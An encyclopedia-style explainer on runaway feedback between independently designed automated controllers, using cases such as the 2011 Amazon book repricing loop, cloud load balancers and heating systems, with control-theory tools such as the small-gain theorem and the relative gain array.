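# Runaway feedback between independently designed automated controllers

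## What is runaway feedback between automated controllers?

An automated controller is a device or program that measures something and acts repeatedly to bring it to a target. Examples include thermostats and the software that reprices goods in an online shop. Many controllers built by different people for different purposes end up acting on the same system or reading one another's outputs. In runaway feedback, their reactions amplify each other, so that a swing or drift grows until it reaches a limit or a person steps in. This can happen even when each controller works well by itself.

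A small, unusually well-documented case occurred on Amazon in April 2011, when a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Eisen (2011) reported in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54, but a seller called profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 for a new one. A second seller, bordeebook, was asking $2,198,177.95 (Gawker, *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*). The next day both prices were higher. Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out the two rules. Once a day profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

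A full round multiplies the price by both ratios, and 0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.268. The price therefore rises by nearly 27% a round and doubles in about three rounds. Ten rounds multiply it by 10.78, which takes $2,198,177.95 to roughly $23,698,700. Eisen recorded a peak of $23,698,655.93, and rounding in the last digit of the larger ratio could account for the difference of about forty dollars. *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (January Magazine, 2011), citing CNN, says Eisen watched the price from April 8 to 18, which fits ten daily rounds. At the same rate, the price would take about 41 days to rise from $135 to $2.2 million, so the two programs may have been raising it for six weeks before Eisen found it.

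Both rules were reasonable. Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to sell it for slightly less than anyone else. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy and counted on its better customer ratings to win an order. It would then have to buy the book elsewhere, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit.

On April 19 profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. By April 23 the price was back up to $237.19, according to Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. Repeating the old ratios from the reset prices never gives exactly that figure, so somebody had probably changed a rule or a price in between. A few days later profnath had dropped out, and The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reported that bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy while another seller wanted $197.67 for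 a better one.

### The vocabulary of feedback

Each seller's repricing program was a controller, and its *controlled system*, the thing it acted on, was the seller's listed price. A *set point* is the target value a controller is designed to hold. Each program's set point was unusual because it was a multiple of the other seller's price, so it moved whenever that price did. The two rules formed a *feedback loop*, in which an action changes a measurement and the measurement changes the next action.

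*Gain* is the size of a controller's response relative to the size of the error or input. It was 0.9983 for profnath's program and 1.270589 for bordeebook's. *Loop gain* is the factor by which a signal is multiplied each time it goes round the loop, in this case 1.268. *Delay* is the time between a change in the controlled system and the effect of the controller's response to it. On Amazon, the delay affected only how fast prices rose. If both programs had repriced every hour, a price of $2.2 million would have reached $23.7 million in ten hours. Delay can do more damage in loops that correct errors, because a correction may arrive after it is no longer needed.

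If someone had tested each program alone against a rival whose price stayed at $100, profnath's program would have set its price at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06, and neither price would have changed again. No such test would have revealed a fault, because the price growth required both programs and a product of gains greater than 1.

A loop gain below 1 would have stopped the growth but not guaranteed a sensible price. If bordeebook's rule had added a flat $30 instead of 27%, the loop gain would have been 0.9983, and the two prices would have settled at around $17,600 after some years of daily rounds.

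Feedback is *positive* when the response adds to the deviation that caused it, as it did with the booksellers, and *negative* when the response opposes the deviation. A thermostat uses negative feedback, and so does the governor of a steam engine, in which spinning weights fly outward as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. Most engineered control uses negative feedback, but a loop with negative feedback can still be unsafe. If the response is too strong, it overshoots the target, and the next response has to correct a new error in the opposite direction.

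In his 1868 paper *On Governors*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described four ways a system can behave after a disturbance: the deviation can grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing with growing size, or swing with shrinking size. A simple loop can show all four. The deviation starts at 10 units from the set point, and each trip round the loop multiplies it by a fixed loop gain, which is negative if the response carries the system past the set point.

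| Loop gain | Deviation in successive rounds | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1.268 | 10, 12.7, 16.1, 20.4 | steady drift away from the target |
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | steady return |
| −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | decaying swing |
| −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 | growing swing |

The booksellers' prices belong in the top row. A decaying swing may be unpleasant for a while, but it dies out without help, unlike a growing swing or a steady drift away from the target. Maxwell ruled out both of these for a good governor. In both, the deviation grows because the magnitude of the loop gain exceeds 1. Real loops are more complex than this one, and a disturbance in them is usually a sum of several such components, so one growing component is enough to make the whole disturbance grow.

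### How controllers come to affect one another

*Coupling* is any path by which one controller's action changes what another measures or can do. An ordinary house with a few automatic devices can have three forms of it.

Two controllers may move the same actuator, the part that does the physical work. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes two apps that command the same window to open and close at the same time. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) classes such contradictory commands as an "actuator race". It also lists a worse variant, loop triggering, where two rules trigger each other and take opposite actions on the same device. The device can then switch back and forth for as long as both rules are active, which engineers call *flapping*.

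Two controllers may instead respond to the same measurement but control separate actuators. For example, a room might have a heater set to 22 °C and an air conditioner set to 20 °C. At 21 °C, the room is too cold for the heater's setting and too warm for the air conditioner's, so both keep running.

Feedback can also arise when one controller reads another's output. Suppose a television raises its volume to stay audible above the noise in the room, and a music speaker beside it does the same. Each detects the other's sound as noise. If both raise their volume by more than the noise has risen, they end up at full volume. The booksellers' programs were linked in the same way, through prices instead of sound, but had no maximum setting.

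Mobile-network engineers have a similar list for a setting with higher stakes. Open RAN is a way of building the radio side of a mobile network from interchangeable parts. It lets an operator run control programs, known as xApps, from several vendors side by side. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three types of conflict recognized by the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the specifications. In a direct conflict, programs issue different commands for the same parameter. For example, a program that manages the network's slices (shares of capacity reserved for particular services) and another that balances load may both change the number of radio resource blocks a slice receives (*Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, 2025). In an indirect conflict, the programs control different parameters but push a shared performance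 measure in opposite directions. These two types correspond closely to the shared window and the shared room temperature.

Implicit conflicts are harder to define, and the definitions differ. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* defines them as cases where one program's setting alters another's in a way that isn't obvious, as when a change in a cell's bandwidth changes the calculation of resource blocks. Fang and colleagues describe a typical case as one where each program respects its own limits but the combination breaks a hidden limit of the system. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) includes dependencies that the programs don't declare, such as a shared queue or the timing of control loops. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025)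 rates implicit conflicts the hardest to detect, which is unsurprising because under all these definitions nobody has documented the coupling. The category seems to describe what the designers know more than how one program affects another.

### What independent design adds

A team that designs two controllers as parts of one machine can model and run them together before delivery. Independent makers often have no chance to do this. The Amazon sellers relied on third-party software that let a seller set a rule such as "always $1 below my rivals", according to Hern (2012), who cites the Financial Times in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*. Nobody had a reason to test profnath's setting against bordeebook's. Once the trouble was visible, an outsider could work out both rules just by watching the listed prices, because each rule depended on a single number.

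Most combinations are harder to predict. Fang and colleagues write that vendors typically design, train and validate xApps in isolation and rarely test them with one another's products, so the joint behavior is typically unknown until deployment. Simulating the network accurately enough to try every combination is costly, and trying untested combinations on a live network puts customers' service at risk. Some conflicts appear only under particular traffic loads or patterns of user movement. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of controllers. Twenty controllers make 190 pairs, not counting larger groups. If a controller is a neural network, engineers can't read its rule from the code.

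Fang and colleagues tried to predict conflicts between two programs without any record of both running together. They assumed that an engineer has only records of each program running while the other sticks to a simple default. They used these records to train models of the programs and the network, then searched for starting conditions likely to set off a conflict. In simulation, their ranking of these conditions reached a rank correlation of about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect, against 0.34 or less for the search methods they compared it with. The separate records evidently contain some information about joint behavior, but a ranking of that quality would still miss a good deal. The conflicts were also mostly losses of performance, and only some conflicts of this kind would grow into a runaway.

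More basically, knowing the parts is not enough because the two systems in a loop influence each other, so reasoning from cause to effect goes in a circle. Åström and Murray (2006) conclude in *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, that one has to analyze the system as a whole. They add that this is harder in large communication networks, where local controllers must decide quickly on local information and time lags vary.

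### Where the boundary lies

Many coupled controllers never run away. The heater and the air conditioner work against each other and waste electricity while both are on, yet the room may stay at a constant 21 °C. Their owner should fix the settings, but this is not runaway feedback, because no swing or drift is growing.

A single badly adjusted controller can produce a growing swing on its own. Maxwell describes a governor, built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, whose strength could be adjusted. Increasing the strength at first made the regulation more rapid, but eventually the governor began a "dancing motion" and the machine's main shaft jerked. The increases had used up the loop's *stability margin*, the extra gain or delay it can take before it becomes unstable. An engineer can tell such a fault from a runaway between controllers by holding the other controllers' outputs constant. A fault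 within one controller, like that in Jenkin's governor, would continue, while a runaway between controllers, like the rising price of the fly book, would stop.

Many identical devices can also fail at once without reacting to one another. If a million thermostats of one model share a clock error and all turn the heating on at midnight, they may cause an enormous surge in demand, but each would have done the same on its own. If the surge then changes something the thermostats measure, the shared fault can trigger a feedback loop in which they react to one another's effects.

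A bizarre outcome is therefore weak evidence about its cause. In December 2022, readers of Language Log's *Book price puzzle* discussed a book listed at more than $33,000. One suggested cause was repricing programs, but one commenter thought it more likely that somebody had pasted a figure into the wrong column of a spreadsheet. The 2011 case was convincing because the same two ratios recurred day after day, to several decimal places.

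Good behavior by each controller alone is also weak evidence that they will behave well together. Maxwell examined a compound governor in which one governor's brake moved a wheel taken from Jenkin's governor, and the wheel worked a steam valve or a stronger brake. For small disturbances, he derived a fifth-degree equation and found two conditions necessary for stability, which were the stability conditions of the two governors taken separately. Engineers had already built and used the compound machine, but Maxwell could not show that the two conditions were sufficient.

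## How can controllers that are stable alone become unstable together?

*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford 2012) uses a thought experiment to show one way that two controllers, each stable alone, can fail together. It imagines two companies that know nothing about each other's software. Company A runs a web application on two virtual servers that it rents from company B. Once a minute, A's load balancer, a program that divides incoming requests among servers, compares the two servers' response times over the past minute and shifts some traffic to the less busy one. To save electricity, B runs a program that measures once a minute how busy each processor has been, then raises the voltage and clock speed of an overworked processor and lowers them for an underused one.

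Ford assumed both programs were well designed. A's load balancer is stable as long as the servers run at a steady speed, and B's program is stable as long as the load does not depend on what B does.

Suppose server 1 is slightly busier than server 2 and both programs act at about the same time. A's load balancer moves traffic away from server 1 while B's program speeds server 1 up. Either action alone would have brought the servers closer to balance, but together they overcorrect, leaving server 1 further below its fair load than it was above it. A minute later both programs respond to this larger error. A's load balancer sends back more traffic than it took away, and B's program slows server 1 down by more than it had sped it up, so the next error is even larger. Soon all the traffic swings back and forth between the servers, which halves the system's capacity. With more than two servers,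 the loss could be worse.

Ford called the example "minimalistic, perhaps contrived" and wrote that he had no definitive evidence that such risks would materialize. He thought engineers might catch this particular fault during testing. He was more worried about combinations that behave well almost all the time but fail badly in rare conditions. Conventional control theory assumes that one designer can at least describe every loop in the system, but cloud companies keep their control rules secret from competitors. The nearest real parallel he cited was internet routing, where engineers already knew that the policies of separate networks could cause flapping.

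### Why the gains add up

A simple model shows where the overcorrection comes from. It is only an illustration and does not describe any real cloud service. Let x be how much busier server 1 is than server 2, in percentage points. Each minute A's program removes a times the imbalance and B's program removes b times the imbalance, so a and b are the two gains. The imbalance then changes from one minute to the next by this rule:

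new x = (1 − a − b) × old x

If both gains are 1.2 and only A's program runs, it multiplies the imbalance by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 each minute, so 10 points become −2, then 0.4, then −0.08. B's program alone does the same. When both run, the factor is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so 10 points become −14, then 19.6, then −27.4. After seven minutes the imbalance would pass 100 points, the largest difference possible.

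The imbalance dies out only if the factor is between −1 and 1, so the total gain, a + b, must be between 0 and 2. Each company can check its own gain but not the total, unless it knows about the other company.

For a system of n identical controllers to be stable, the gain of each must be below 2/n. A gain of 1 looks ideal when one controller is tested alone because it removes the whole error in one step. Two such controllers produce a swing that never dies out, and three double the error every minute. Twenty controllers would need gains below 0.1 each, but a controller working alone would be slow at that setting, taking 22 minutes to remove 90% of an imbalance at a gain of 0.1. A designer who doesn't know how many other controllers there will be has no good way to choose a gain.

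The gains add up because each controller measures before the other's correction has taken effect. If B's program acted half a minute after A's and measured the imbalance that A had left, the factors would multiply instead. The product of −0.2 and −0.2 is 0.04, so 96% of the imbalance would disappear within a minute. The instability in Ford's example therefore requires the two programs to act at nearly the same time. He argued that this would happen eventually, because their clocks probably run at slightly different rates. If one program acted every 60 seconds and the other every 60.1 seconds, they would coincide about once every ten hours, so a one-hour joint test could easily miss it.

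Controllers can also destabilize each other when each has its own measurement. Suppose two identical controllers have gain a, and each correction also moves the other controller's measurement by a fraction c as much. If the two errors are equal, each round of corrections multiplies them by 1 − a(1 + c). With a = 1.2, the pair is stable against such errors as long as c is below two-thirds. If the errors are equal but opposite, the factor is 1 − a(1 − c), which exceeds 1 for every positive gain once c exceeds 1, so the errors grow. Each controller then affects the other's measurement more than its own, and the engineer should swap the connections. The relative gain array, which measures interaction between loops, helps engineers choose these pairings.

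GlobalSpec's *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* describes a harsher case, Rosenbrock's system, which has two inputs and two outputs. The textbook gives each loop a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which responds to both the present error and the accumulated error. With a gain of 19, each controller works well while the other is off, but the system is unstable when both are on. Getting reasonable behavior required lowering the gains to 2 and 0.8, which made the responses much slower. The textbook calls the example "somewhat extreme", but it is a useful warning because the response of each output to each input looks harmless.

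### What delay does

Suppose now that the programs work from older measurements. If their figures are d minutes older than in the first model and K is the total gain, the rule becomes

x(t + 1) = x(t) − K × x(t − d)

A controller working from old figures goes on correcting an error after it has gone. The exact condition for the imbalance to die out is

0 < K < 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, credit this result to Levin and May, who published it in 1976 in a journal of population biology. The limit falls quickly as the delay grows:

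| Extra delay d (minutes) | Limit on total gain | Limit for each of 2 identical controllers | Limit for each of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.142 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.075 | 0.015 |

For long delays, the limit on gain is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. Similarly, Hrabalová and Tomášek note in *On stability regions of the modified midpoint method for a linear delay* that if a controller acts continuously instead of once a minute, its gain multiplied by the delay must stay below π/2, or about 1.57. A controller that corrects at a rate of 10% of the error per minute therefore tolerates a delay of nearly 16 minutes. Two such controllers acting on the same error tolerate less than 8 minutes.

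Added delay can make a stable pair of controllers unstable. Two controllers with gains of 0.6 each have a total gain of 1.2, well below the limit of 2 that applies with no extra delay. One extra minute of delay lowers the limit to 1. Each controller is still stable alone, but together they produce a swing that grows by nearly 10% a minute and doubles in less than eight minutes. An ordinary change could cause this delay, such as a monitoring service reporting its averages a minute later than before.

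The formula assumes that all the controllers have the same delay. In this model, a controller with a gain of 2.5 and no extra delay is unstable alone, but adding a second controller with a gain of 0.8 and one minute of extra delay makes the system stable, because the late correction partly cancels the overshoot. Adding up the gains is therefore reliable only for controllers that respond to the same error at the same time.

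### How neighbors use up a stability margin

Engineers usually express a loop's stability margin with two numbers. One is the *gain margin*, the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop reaches the limit of stability. With one minute of extra delay, a controller with a gain of 0.5 reaches that limit at a gain of 1, so its gain margin is 2. Adding one identical neighbor doubles the total gain to 1, the limit of stability, and leaves no margin.

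| Identical controllers | Total gain | Imbalance in successive minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 | swing dies out |
| 2 | 1 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 | swing repeats every six minutes |
| 3 | 1.5 | 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25 | swing grows |

Engineers express the lag in a control loop's response as an angle, with 360° for one full cycle of an oscillation. If the response lags by 180°, or half a cycle, a correction meant to oppose the error reinforces it. The *phase margin* is how much more lag the loop can take before reaching this point, measured at the frequency where an oscillation comes back around the loop at its original size.

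For the single controller in the table, this swing lasts 12.4 minutes and the phase margin is about 47°, which is equivalent to 1.6 minutes of further delay. Adding the second controller reduces the phase margin to zero without adding any delay. It doubles the gain, so the swing that comes back at full size is now a faster one of six minutes, and a one-minute delay is a larger fraction of that shorter swing.

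O'Reilly's *Process Control* recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60°. In this model, a controller with a gain margin of 2.5 stays stable with one identical neighbor but not with two. Designers normally keep the margin to cover errors in their own model of the controlled system, and an unknown neighbor uses up some of that margin.

A large phase margin also doesn't guarantee stability when the designer's model is inaccurate. NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a workshop lecture, compares two controllers for the same simple process, whose behavior the designer knows less accurately for fast changes than for slow ones. The faster controller has a phase margin of 76°, which exceeds the textbook recommendation, but a modeling error only 70% as large as the designer allowed for can make it oscillate indefinitely. The slower one has a phase margin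 of 91° and tolerates errors about 3.3 times the allowance. An unknown neighboring controller is one kind of modeling error because it changes how the controlled system responds.

### The small-gain theorem

Independent makers need a condition they can check on their own products before anyone connects them. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, the control theorist George Zames (1966) looked for conditions like this that apply even to systems that change over time or whose response is not proportional to their input. The best-known result is the small-gain theorem.

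Here, the gain of a system is the largest possible ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input, over all inputs. Size means the strength of the whole signal over time. Suppose that two systems are each stable, have gains γ₁ and γ₂, and feed into each other. The theorem guarantees that the loop is stable if

γ₁ × γ₂ < 1

A disturbance of size 1 has a size of at most γ₁γ₂ after one trip round the loop, at most (γ₁γ₂)² after two trips, and so on. These contributions add up to at most 1/(1 − γ₁γ₂). If γ₁γ₂ is 0.9, the loop is stable, but the total could still be ten times the original disturbance.

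The Amazon sellers' rules fail this test, but they would pass it with the flat $30 markup from the earlier example.

The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A loop that fails it may still be stable, because the theorem uses only the size of each response and ignores its direction and timing. In the two-server model, the servers and A's program can be treated as one system and B's program as the other. Suppose A's program has a gain of 0.5 and no extra delay. If something outside adds 1 point of imbalance every minute, the imbalance settles at 2 points, where A's program removes 1 point a minute. No other input of the same size produces a larger imbalance, so this system's gain is 2. The theorem therefore guarantees stability only if B's program has a gain below 0.5, whereas the exact rule allows any gain up to 1.5.

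The caution is needed because B's program might push in the wrong direction. If it had a gain of −0.5, it would cancel A's corrections and the imbalance would never shrink. Someone who knows only the size of the program's gain can't safely allow a larger one unless they also learn that it pushes the right way. NASA's lecture proves that, for linear systems, if the known system's gain exceeds 1/m, there is always a stable neighbor with a gain below m that makes the loop unstable. That neighbor can be as simple as a fixed gain with a suitable delay.

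In some cases the theorem is no stricter than the sum rule. If A's program has a gain of 1.2, the most damaging input alternates in direction every minute and produces a gain of 1.25. The theorem then requires B's gain to be below 0.8, as does the sum rule. An overcorrecting neighbor produces this kind of alternating input.

The theorem also applies to systems with several inputs and outputs. NASA's example is a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two control channels. Its largest gain is 10.05, so some combination of roughly 10% errors in the two channels can make it unstable. These errors may include one channel's command leaking into the other, a form of coupling.

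Information about timing can make such tests less conservative. Yang, Chen and Qiu (2025) study a small-phase condition, which limits how far responses can shift in time instead of how large they can be. They prove that it is necessary and sufficient for symmetric systems, which occur in many applications. To use it, makers would have to share the timing of their controllers' responses as well as their strength.

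### Conflicting set points

Two controllers can drive each other to extremes while the quantity they control stays steady. This can happen with *integrating* controllers, which keep changing their output for as long as an error lasts. Even a small constant error eventually produces an arbitrarily large output, so their gain, as the small-gain theorem defines it, is unlimited, and the theorem cannot be used to show that they are stable together.

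Suppose a room has a heater set to 22 °C and a cooler set to 21 °C. Each device changes its output by 0.1 kilowatts a minute for every degree of error, and the room needs 1 kilowatt of heat to stay at 21.5 °C. At that temperature, the room is half a degree below the heater's setting and half a degree above the cooler's, so both outputs rise by 0.05 kilowatts a minute. Because they rise equally, the net heat stays at 1 kilowatt and the temperature does not change.

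If the heater starts at 1 kilowatt and the cooler at zero, an hour later they are running at 4 and 3 kilowatts. If 4 kilowatts is the heater's maximum, the cooler's power rises slightly more until the room reaches 21 °C, and then both stay where they are. If the cooler's maximum were 2 kilowatts instead, it would reach that after 40 minutes. The heater would then bring the room to 22 °C and hold it there with the cooler at full power. In either case, the room settles at the temperature set on the device that did not reach its limit first, and running both devices this way is very expensive.

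The heater and air conditioner described earlier also worked against each other, but neither increased its output over time. Here both outputs drift upward because each device keeps canceling the other's effect, which makes this runaway feedback. The room temperature stays stable, so the fault shows up in the power readings and not on the thermometer.

Giving both devices the same set point may not be enough, because two sensors rarely give exactly the same reading. If the heater's sensor reads 0.1 °C lower than the cooler's, the outputs still climb, although they take ten hours to rise by 3 kilowatts. If it reads higher, both outputs fall toward zero and do no harm.

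GlobalSpec's textbook shows the same weakness in two motors that turn one shaft. The motors have identical PI controllers with the same target speed. In a simulation, a brief measurement error in the second controller permanently leaves the first motor with much more of the load, while the second brakes the shaft. The controllers do nothing to restore the balance, because each responds only to the speed, which is correct. The textbook's remedy is to allow only one integrating controller for the shaft.

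Buildings waste energy in a similar way even without a runaway. UC Davis' *Thermostat Wars* describes offices where several zones share one air handler. If someone sets a low temperature in one zone, the air handler has to send cool air to all of them, and the system reheats it for the zones that don't need cooling. According to National Research Council Canada's guidance on its building codes, a rule against this sort of conflict is meant to limit the probability that controls will call for heating and cooling in the same space at once.

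## How do engineers measure the interaction between control loops?

An industrial plant can have thousands of control loops, according to *Interaction*, a textbook chapter on process control. Engineers usually tune them one at a time, so they need to know which loops will disturb each other. They can measure this with the relative gain array, which Edgar Bristol proposed in 1966. For a pair of loops, they can calculate the array from only four numbers.

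The four numbers are steady-state gains. Controller 1 uses actuator 1 to hold measurement 1 at its set point, and controller 2 does the same with actuator 2 and measurement 2. The gain g₁₂ is how far measurement 1 eventually moves when actuator 2 moves by one unit and neither controller reacts. The other three gains are defined the same way.

Suppose actuator 1 moves by one unit. Measurement 1 changes by g₁₁ and measurement 2 by g₂₁. If controller 2 is on and has integral action, it moves actuator 2 by −g₂₁/g₂₂ to bring measurement 2 back to its set point. That changes measurement 1 by a further −g₁₂g₂₁/g₂₂. Bristol's λ is the gain of loop 1 with controller 2 off divided by its gain with controller 2 on:

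λ = 1 / (1 − κ), where κ = (g₁₂ × g₂₁) / (g₁₁ × g₂₂)

If either cross-gain is zero, κ is 0 and λ is 1, so controller 2 does not change the gain of loop 1. The units cancel out.

In a shower, one controller might adjust the hot tap to hold the total flow while another adjusts the cold tap to hold the temperature. When the hot and cold flows are equal, κ is −1. If the first controller adds 1 liter a minute of hot water, the water gets warmer and the second adds 1 liter a minute of cold. The total flow rises by 2 liters a minute instead of 1, so λ is 0.5. If the flow controller was tuned with the cold tap fixed, its loop now has twice the intended gain, at least for slow changes.

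Two adjoining rooms have a κ of 0.64 if each room's heater warms its own room by 1 °C per kilowatt and the other room by 0.8 °C. An extra kilowatt in room 1 warms room 2 by 0.8 °C, so controller 2 cuts its own heater by 0.8 kilowatts, which cools room 1 by 0.64 °C. Room 1 gains only 0.36 °C overall, and λ is about 2.8. Controller 1 has to supply nearly three times as much heat as its designer expected, and its response is sluggish.

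Now suppose heater 2 warms room 1 by 1.5 °C per kilowatt, while the other three gains are 1. An extra kilowatt from heater 1 makes controller 2 cut heater 2's output by one kilowatt, and room 1 ends up half a degree colder. Here κ is 1.5 and λ is −2.

| κ | λ | Gain of loop 1 once controller 2 is on | λ if the engineer swaps the actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | doubles | 0.5 |
| 0.64 | 2.8 | falls to 36% | −1.8 |
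| 1.5 | −2 | reverses, at half the size | 3 |

Bristol recommended connecting each controller to the actuator that gives a positive λ as close to 1 as possible. According to *Interaction*, a decoupler can significantly improve control if λ is below 0.67 or above 1.5. A decoupler mixes the two controllers' commands so that each controller mainly affects its own measurement.

Two controllers acting on the same quantity have a κ of exactly 1, so λ is infinite. This is true of the heater and cooler with conflicting set points and of the two programs in Ford's cloud example. Swapping the actuators doesn't help in either case.

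### Integral action and switched-off loops

A negative λ is dangerous when the controllers have integral action. In the third example, controller 1 keeps raising the heat while room 1 is too cold. With controller 2 on, the extra heat eventually makes room 1 colder, so controller 1 adds more. Lowering controller 1's gain slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

An engineer could reverse controller 1 so that it cuts the heat when room 1 is cold. This works if controller 2 is faster than controller 1. But if somebody switches controller 2 off, controller 1 will drive the temperature further and further from its target.

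In his doctoral thesis, *Interaction Measures for Systems Under Decentralized Control* (1986), which builds on his work with Manfred Morari and Bradley Holt, Grosdidier proved that this dilemma is unavoidable. Suppose the controlled system is stable without control, the controllers have integral action, and one loop with a negative λ operates separately from the rest. Then, under mild technical conditions, at least one of three things is true: the whole system is unstable, that loop is unstable by itself, or the remaining loops are unstable without it.

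A system has *integrity* if it stays stable when a loop goes out of service. This matters for independently made controllers because one owner may switch a controller off for maintenance without telling the others. Grosdidier also counts a fully open valve as a failure, because the controller cannot open it further. His definitions assume that somebody has noticed the fault and taken the controller offline, but a controller still acting on a broken sensor can do more damage than one that is offline.

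A related test uses the Niederlinski index, the determinant of the steady-state gain matrix divided by the product of the gains g₁₁, g₂₂ and so on. For two loops it equals 1 − κ, or 1/λ, which gives 2, 0.36 and −0.5 in the three examples. If each loop is stable alone and the index is negative, the loops are unstable together at every gain. Grosdidier showed that the converse holds only for systems of one or two loops, although Niederlinski had claimed in 1971 that it held in general.

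With two loops, if λ is positive, there are always settings cautious enough for either loop to fail without destabilizing the other. With three loops, there may be no pairing that makes every λ positive. Grosdidier gives an example in which two of the three measurements each have a positive λ with only one actuator, and it is the same actuator for both, so one of them has to be paired with an actuator for which its λ is not positive.

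A very large λ is also a warning. When κ is 0.95, λ is 20. An increase of just over 5% in either cross-gain would then take κ past 1 and make λ negative. One owner could change a gain by that much with an ordinary equipment upgrade.

### What steady-state gains leave out

A pair of loops with a positive λ can still be unstable at its existing settings. For the two identical controllers modeled earlier, with a cross-effect of c, κ is c². If c is 0.8, λ is 2.8, as in the two rooms, yet the pair is unstable at a gain of 1.2. Any gain below 1.11 would make it stable. When c exceeds 1, λ is negative and the engineer has to swap the connections. Rosenbrock's system, which also needed lower gains, has a λ of 3.

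The array can also miss coupling entirely. *Interaction* describes a system in which actuator 2 affects measurement 1 only while the actuator is moving, so the steady-state cross-gain is zero and λ is exactly 1. With two fast PI controllers, the system is stable and responds quickly, but it becomes unstable if either loop is broken. Two firms that relied on the array would wrongly conclude that their controllers were independent.

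Grosdidier's thesis adds a measure that covers fast changes as well as slow ones. It limits how strongly each loop, running alone, may respond at each frequency. The strength of the response is the size of the swing in the loop's measurement divided by the size of the swing in its set point. If every loop stays below the limit at every frequency, the whole system is stable. For two loops, the limit is 1/√|κ|, with κ calculated at each frequency.

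In the two-controller model with c at 0.8, the ceiling is 1.25. When the set point alternates every minute, a controller with a gain of 1.2 responds with a swing 1.5 times as large, so it fails the test. With a gain of 1.11, the response just reaches the ceiling, which agrees with the exact limit. The test can be too strict for other systems. The shower's ceiling is 1 for slow changes, and any controller with integral action reaches it, so the shower fails even though careful tuning would make it stable.

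Manufacturers could check their own products against such an upper limit without seeing anyone else's, but someone would still have to calculate the limit from a model of the whole controlled system.

### Fixed modes

Engineers divide a linear system's behavior into *modes*, components that each grow or decay at their own rate. In 1973, Wang and Davison defined a *decentralized fixed mode* as one that stays the same whatever constant gains the local controllers use, if each controller receives only its own measurement. If such a mode grows, no local tuning can stabilize the system.

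Suppose a backlog of jobs grows by 10% a minute. Firm A's program measures the backlog but can't affect it, while Firm B's program controls the servers that could clear the backlog but doesn't measure it. The backlog keeps growing whatever gains the firms choose, but Firm B could clear it if Firm A shared its measurements.

Wang and Davison showed that controllers with memory can't move a fixed mode either. They also showed that suitable local controllers can bring every other mode as close as desired to any chosen rate. Some set of linear, time-invariant local controllers can therefore stabilize a system if and only if all its fixed modes decay by themselves. In *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures*, Alavian and Rotkowitz (2017) point out that the original paper proved only the initial step of each result. They supplied full proofs and extended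 both results to systems where controllers share some measurements but not others. They also note that nonlinear or time-varying controllers may face fewer fixed modes, though such controllers would not help in the backlog example.

Even without harmful fixed modes, separate firms may not find the right controllers. The theorem shows that a suitable set exists, but the usual way to find it is to design all the controllers together. Bakule and Lunze, in *Decentralized Design of Feedback Control for Large-Scale Systems*, distinguish decentralized control, where the controllers run separately, from decentralized design, where different people also design them separately. In their typical case, each designer has a complete model of one subsystem and only limited knowledge of the others. They write that researchers began to study decentralized design only in the late 1970s.

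### Comparing impedances

Power engineers have the most advanced tests for separately designed controllers. Solar farms, batteries and high-voltage direct-current lines connect to the grid through converters, electronic devices whose behavior depends largely on their control software. Ahmadloo (2022), in *Control Loop Interactions and Their Mitigation Schemes in VSC-HVDC Systems*, notes that future grids will combine converters from several vendors. Interactions are harder to manage when one converter station is already operating and nobody can retune it.

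The standard test doesn't require knowledge of a converter's internal design. An engineer adds a small oscillation to the voltage at the converter's terminals, measures the resulting oscillation in the current, and repeats this over a range of frequencies. The ratio of voltage to current is the converter's *impedance*, and its inverse is the *admittance*. In 1976, R. D. Middlebrook used impedances to study how a filter could destabilize the regulated power supply it feeds. The combination stays stable if the filter's output impedance is well below the supply's input impedance at every frequency. This condition is an application of the small-gain theorem, because the ratio of the filter's impedance to the supply's acts as a loop gain.

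Suppose a converter draws a constant 4 kilowatts at 400 volts, which takes 10 amperes. If the voltage falls by 1%, its controller raises the current by about 1% to keep the power constant, whereas an ordinary resistor would draw less current. For small, slow changes, the converter therefore behaves like a resistance of −40 ohms, and the extra current lowers the voltage further. A source with an impedance far below 40 ohms can stay stable, but one with a higher impedance may start to oscillate.

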